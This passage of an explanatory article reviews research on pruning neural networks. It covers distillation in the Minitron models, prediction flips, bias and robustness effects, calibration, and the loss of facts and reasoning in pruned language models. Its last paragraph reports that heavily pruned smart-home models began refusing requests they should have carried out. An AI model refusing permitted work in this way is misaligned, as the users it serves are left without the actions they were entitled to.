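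Their formula also shows how long training must run before pruning beats dense training. Chinchilla's rule of thumb is that training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per weight. If the hardware skips zeros, the training length at which 50% sparsity starts to beat a dense network of equal final size and equal compute is less than three times the Chinchilla length for text and less than twice for images. If the hardware does all the multiplications anyway, the thresholds rise to about 70 times for text and five times for images, though some small models do train for that long. The sparsity patterns that current chips can exploit also help less. Keeping one weight in four in a fixed pattern gave a multiplier of only 1.62, hardly better than keeping two in four.

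Frantar and colleagues also pruned image Transformers that had already finished training, using 5.6% of the original training budget. To match the results at 50% and 75% sparsity, a network pruned during its first training run needs four to five times as much data as that pruning used, but only about a quarter as much as the original training and the pruning combined. It therefore makes sense to prune a good trained model if one is already available, and otherwise to prune during training.

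### Pruning with a teacher

Developers who prune released language models usually add distillation. The small model, or student, learns from the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the student's loss at each position depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation the loss is

−Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, so the student also learns which other tokens would have been plausible.

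Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, made the Minitron models this way. They ran 1,024 text samples through Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B to see which neurons, heads and channels were most active, cut out the rest, and retrained with the 15-billion-parameter model as the teacher. For the 4-billion-parameter size, they compared several ways of training:

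| 4-billion-parameter model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random start | 400 billion | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Pruned from 15 billion | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15 billion, with teacher | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B, with teacher | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. MMLU has exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Pruning alone added almost five points on HellaSwag and nothing on MMLU. Using the teacher added 13 points on MMLU and almost nothing on HellaSwag.

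Muralidharan and colleagues gave the runs with a teacher fewer tokens to allow for the compute the teacher uses, but the reduction looks too small. By the usual estimates, each token takes about 25 billion operations for the student and another 31 billion for the teacher, so training on 100 billion tokens with a teacher takes as much compute as training on some 220 billion without one. The randomly initialised model still does worse after this correction, because it was close to guessing on MMLU even after 400 billion tokens. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Training its 15.6 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens took around 200 times as much compute as the 150-billion-token run.

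It is unclear whether Sheared LLaMA was retrained with a teacher. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods that use one, but Muralidharan and colleagues count it among earlier work without one and describe themselves as the first to use a teacher for language models pruned in this way. In their tests, a Sheared LLaMA model with 2.7 billion weights scored 26.4% on MMLU, against 58.6% for the finished Minitron 4B. The two models were pruned from different parents, so the difference in scores doesn't measure what the teacher added. Xu and colleagues used no teacher in their own runs, and they acknowledge that one might have narrowed or closed the gap for structured pruning.

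### The same teacher for the small dense network

The Minitron table doesn't include a randomly initialised network trained with the 15-billion-parameter teacher, so we can't tell how much of the 37.8% score on MMLU depends on the inherited weights. A small dense network might have gained just as much from training with the same teacher.

In a shorter experiment in the same paper, the best network pruned to about 8 billion weights had a loss of 2.05 after 1.8 billion tokens, while one that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95. The paper also reports how far the random network's predictions were from the teacher's, so that network may have trained with the teacher. But 1.8 billion tokens is very little training for a model of that size, so the result mostly confirms that pruning gives a head start.

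Results from other models are mixed. *Where to Begin* (Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models initialised from part of a large one consistently beat randomly initialised models of similar size at equal compute. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) finds that starting from inherited weights works much better than starting from random ones, and that using a teacher adds only a little more. *KDFP* (2026) reports that students made by removing layers from the teacher did so poorly on a limited training budget that the experiments used ready-trained small models instead. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that making the student by pruning the teacher can tie the student too closely to the teacher's architecture and limit generalisation.

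Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied how much a teacher helps a student when there is no pruning. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. A teacher helped when the student had a modest amount of text, but with enough text or compute, ordinary training always caught up and then did better. A stronger teacher could make a student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. When the teacher's training was counted, the student's loss was always higher than ordinary training could reach with the same total compute.

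So a small dense network trained with the same teacher would probably close part of the gap in the Minitron table, and more of it in a longer run. But Busbridge and colleagues measured loss, not exam scores, and the teacher's big effect in the Minitron table was on MMLU. To settle the question, someone would need to train a pruned network and a randomly initialised one of the same shape, with the same teacher, on a few hundred billion tokens each.

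Developers already make small language models by pruning larger ones. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, MN-Minitron-8B, that beat similar-sized open models of its time across a set of common tests. It also describes two 4-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, one pruned by width and the other by depth, and the width-pruned version did better. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to a Polish model. For the *Ministral 3* (2026) family, developers pruned Mistral Small 3.1 in stages to smaller and smaller sizes, using the original as the teacher each time. They report that this takes far less compute than training each small model from scratch.

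Pruning still saves training compute if the parent model is useful in its own right. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that their method reduces the compute needed to train a family of 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.8. One training step takes 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations at the three sizes, and the two pruned models need only a fortieth as many steps. By the same figures, a developer who wanted only the two smaller models would use about a fifth more compute by training the parent first than by training both from scratch, and one who wanted only the smallest would use 3.7 times as much, even without counting the compute needed to run the teacher, which the calculation leaves out.

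## Does equal average accuracy mean equally good generalisation?

No, a pruned network can match its parent's average accuracy and still get different examples right. Heavy pruning mostly changes the answers on unusual or ambiguous examples. On corrupted images, pruned networks do better than their parents in some studies and worse in others, depending largely on how researchers pruned and retrained them. Most studies don't include a small dense network for comparison, so the harm they report may come from having few weights rather than from pruning.

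Two networks that each misclassify 10% of the test images can differ on up to 20% of them, if they never misclassify the same image. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found such differences, which they call "flips", in compressed language models whose accuracy had hardly changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at 1,707 public test results for compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same score as the original model. Half of those still differed from the original on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, a model stored with fewer bits per weight, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

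Some predictions would change even without compression. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unpruned image Transformer changed its prediction on 6% to 10% of images. Networks that Evci and colleagues pruned separately also disagreed on some ImageNet images despite equal accuracy. A count of changed predictions is therefore a poor measure of compression's effect unless it excludes the changes that retraining alone would cause.

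### Which images pruning changes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, reduced this noise by training 30 networks at each sparsity, using Zhu and Gupta's gradual schedule. For each test image, they took the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks and the most common among 30 unpruned ones. If the two differed, they counted the image as changed by pruning. They also tested, class by class, whether accuracy had moved by more or less than the average. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes:

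| Networks | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| Unpruned, weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The second row measures noise, because rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network. A test at the 5% significance level would also pick out about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the results at 30% sparsity are indistinguishable from noise. Pruning hurt a few classes badly and helped others slightly. This uneven effect is clear at 70% sparsity, although accuracy has dropped by only 1.7 points. It is larger at 90%, but by then the networks no longer have equal accuracy.

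To find out what the images that pruned networks classified differently had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed classification. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. They saw several objects in 59% of the changed images and 40% of the others, and found that 44% of the changed images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Blurred or otherwise degraded images were equally common in both groups.

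Even the unpruned networks correctly classified only 40% of the images whose majority answer changed at 90% sparsity, compared with 77% of the whole test set. This is partly a result of the method, since a majority vote flips most easily when the networks already disagreed. Where the official label is wrong, a changed answer may be an improvement, which fits the earlier finding that heavy pruning stops networks from memorising wrong labels.

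### Uneven harm between groups of people

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using networks that classify whether a person is blond. Pruning to 95% sparsity reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives error rates before and after pruning, calculated from the relative increases in the paper.

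| Group | Wrongly called blond | Blond people missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| Young | 2.59% → 2.68% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 5.2% → 6.2% |
| Not young | 3.18% → 4.33% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 5.7% → 7.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the rate rose by half for men and by only 6% for women. They link this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. But that column covers people who are not blond, and men without blond hair are common in the data. Rarity should mainly make the network miss more blond men, but the miss rate rose less for men than for women. Total errors grew by a quarter for both sexes. The evidence of harm to older people is more convincing, because every kind of error rose more for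 them than for the young.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace such differences to the size of a group's gradients and how close its examples lie to the decision boundary. Deleting the same weights raises the loss more for a group with larger gradients, because its loss changes more steeply with the weights. For examples near the boundary, a small change in the output is enough to change the answer.

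*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested CelebA networks at 80% to 99.5% sparsity and reported that longer training made them more accurate and less biased.

Both studies by Hooker and colleagues compared pruned networks only with large dense ones. A small dense network would also have little capacity to spare for rare cases and might well do worse on them.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

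Researchers test a network's robustness by training it on undamaged images, then testing it on images with added noise, blur, fog or similar damage. Hooker and colleagues found that gradual pruning made ResNet-50 more fragile on ImageNet. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 5% of its original value on clean images, 8% on brightened images and 40% (from 42.2% to 25.3%) on images with impulse noise, which is random black and white specks. At 70% sparsity, the drop with impulse noise was 10%.

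Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that the pruning method was to blame. They trained five networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, pruned them to between 50% and 95% sparsity with six methods, and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. The methods fell into three groups:

- **Fine-tuning and gradual pruning** made networks less robust than their dense parents, especially at high sparsity. This agrees with Hooker and colleagues.
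- **Rewinding**, of either the weights or the learning rate, gave moderate and consistent gains on both clean and corrupted images.
- **Choosing a mask over untrained random weights** gave the largest gains on corrupted images, even where clean accuracy was slightly below the parent's. At high sparsity, it worked better the larger the starting network was.

Diffenderfer and colleagues compared their pruned networks with ordinary dense baselines, so extra training could explain the second group's results, as it did for clean images. The methods in the third group never train the weights, so extra weight training cannot explain why they help, and the reason is still unclear.

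A newer study supports the suspicion about training. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, made tickets from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single round of pruning, reset them to their starting weights and trained them once. These tickets had no robustness advantage. At 50% sparsity they matched the parent on both clean and corrupted images. At 95% they were 1.2 points worse on clean images and 4.2 points worse on corrupted ones.

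Kim also included a small dense network in a separate set of runs at 80% sparsity:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Review decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense | 94.5% | 72.4% | – |
| Pruned once by magnitude | 94.2% | 71.9% | 6.9% |
| Lottery ticket | 94.4% | 71.3% | 8.5% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 94.3% | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| Random mask | 93.7% | 70.6% | 10.0% |
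| Small dense | 88.1% | 61.0% | 21.6% |

On this evidence, pruning lowers robustness by about one point and starting with a small network lowers it by eleven. But the small network seems to be a weak baseline. Its clean accuracy is well below the roughly 92% that ResNet-20 reaches in other studies with about 0.27 million weights. The pruned networks here have 2.2 million weights, so the small network must have been either much smaller than they were or badly trained.

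The last column matters when, for example, a company accepts a network's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and sends the least confident 10% of images to a person. If the company replaces this parent network with a lottery ticket and keeps the threshold, 8.5% of all images move from accepted to reviewed or the reverse. If the share sent for review stays at 10%, more than two fifths of the reviewed images are ones whose answers the company would have accepted before. Yet the ticket's predicted class differs from the parent's on only 4.8% of images.

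In one comparison by Diffenderfer and colleagues, a wide ResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed scored 91.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, over two points more than a dense ResNeXt-29 trained with the same data augmentation. The two networks differ in architecture as well as in pruning, so this is only weak evidence against small dense networks.

Light sparsity seems to carry less risk, and may help. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that networks kept at 10% to 50% sparsity throughout training were more robust to corruption than full-size dense ones. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) tested ResNet-50 on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as wildlife photographs from new locations. At 20% to 40% sparsity, its method matched or beat most of the full-size dense alternatives, though the method was designed to remove weights that serve only one kind of image. For heavier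 pruning, *Lost in Pruning* (2021) found that adding corruptions to the retraining data protects a network against those corruptions, but much less reliably against others.

### Is the network's confidence right?

A well-calibrated network is correct on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Large networks that have memorised noisy labels tend to be overconfident.

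Arora and colleagues tested whether pruning corrects overconfidence. They first used artificial data with two classes, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class at every point. The large dense network was confident even near the border between the classes, where the correct class was uncertain. The best pruned network and the best small dense network were both almost perfectly calibrated, which suggests that the improvement came from having fewer weights.

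On real images, the pruned networks were less confident than the dense networks they came from, so much so that they were underconfident. Measured against correct test labels, the calibration error on MNIST was 0.114 for the pruned network and 0.052 for the dense one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.122 and 0.101. This is probably due to noise in the training labels. When 20% of the labels are scrambled among ten classes, about 82% of images keep their correct label, so a network that has learned the noise accurately should be only about 82% confident even on an obvious image. Measured against noisy test labels, the pruned networks were nearly perfectly calibrated.

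These results may not carry over to clean training data. Arora and colleagues mention contrary evidence that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise became overconfident after pruning. Retraining alone can also change confidence. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, fine-tuning raised an unpruned Transformer's average confidence from 78% to about 90%.

### Language models lose facts first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) separately tested how well models recall facts from training and how well they use information in the prompt, two abilities that ordinary test scores combine. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and did not retrain them. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

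| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, nothing to help in the prompt | 30% |
| Questions from a knowledge database, nothing to help | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage containing the answer | 50% |
| Questions from web searches, with such a passage | 60% |
| The same questions, with a passage giving a made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% |
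| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

The made-up answers matter because a model cannot get them from memory. Jin, Clement and colleagues conjecture that storing more facts takes proportionally more weights, whereas one compact procedure for learning from examples can serve many tasks.

They also tested small dense models from the OPT family, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion cut fact recall by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion-weight model was still good enough at answering questions that came with a passage. Small size therefore seems to cause the pattern, with or without pruning. The OPT model sizes are too far apart to confirm the 30% threshold for dense models, since going from 30 billion to 13 billion is already a 57% cut. The pattern also doesn't show whether pruned models or small dense ones have better fact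 recall.

Figures in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) allow a rough comparison at similar size, on MMLU and on FreebaseQA, which asks for facts.

| Model | MMLU | FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, dense | 77.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, two of every four weights removed in most layers | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 43% sparsity, amount chosen for each layer | 56.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 71.3% | 32.4% |

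The small dense model clearly beats both pruned ones, although each pruned model has slightly more weights. This result does not contradict the gains from long retraining in the previous section, because the pruned models here had little or no recovery, and even the better one had twice its parent's perplexity. The difference between the two pruned models also shows how much fact recall depends on the pruning method.

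### Knowing an answer and producing it

Some of the lost knowledge is still in the model. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) concluded that compression displaces knowledge more than it erases it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with questions in nine languages. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and gave the model a passage with each question, so the test did not measure memory for facts. Accuracy on free answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

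Of the questions that the parent had answered correctly both freely and as multiple choice, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English. The first token of the right answer had typically dropped to third or fourth in the model's ranking. Sampling ten answers produced the right one about as often as before pruning (56.3% of questions, against 57.0%), and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the Swahili gap from 23.5 points to 5.5. In smaller Qwen models, pruning damaged multiple-choice answers at least as much as free ones.

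Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how good a pruned model is, and can even rise as the model gets worse. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), narrowing a 3-billion-weight Llama model cut its MMLU score from 56% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while its score on a truthfulness test rose from 39% to 46%. The paper attributes the rise to the scoring rule, which can give a higher score to a model that spreads its probability more evenly over the options.

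Reasoning models produce long answers, which gives pruning more chances to do harm. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning in compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, but *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that pruning can still harm reasoning. Of the hard mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test that an unpruned reasoning model had solved, the pruned model still solved 89% at 10% sparsity and 68% at 50%. On a coding test, the figures were 81% and 38%. Some of the loss at 10% is probably chance, since such models do not solve the same problems on every attempt. The larger loss at 50% came mainly from answers that never ended. Their share rose from 3% to 19% in mathematics and from 3% to 38% in coding, and the pruned models repeated earlier steps more often.

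Fine-tuning on the task does not remove the problem. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four language models and then trained them to turn spoken requests into commands for household devices. Accuracy fell sharply after only a little pruning in models that use all their weights for every token, but mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, tolerated much more. Pruned models lost the details of a command, such as which device to adjust, before they lost its general purpose, and heavily pruned ones began to refuse requests they should have carried out. Like most of these recent tests, this one compared pruned models with unpruned ones, so a small dense model might have made the same mistakes.
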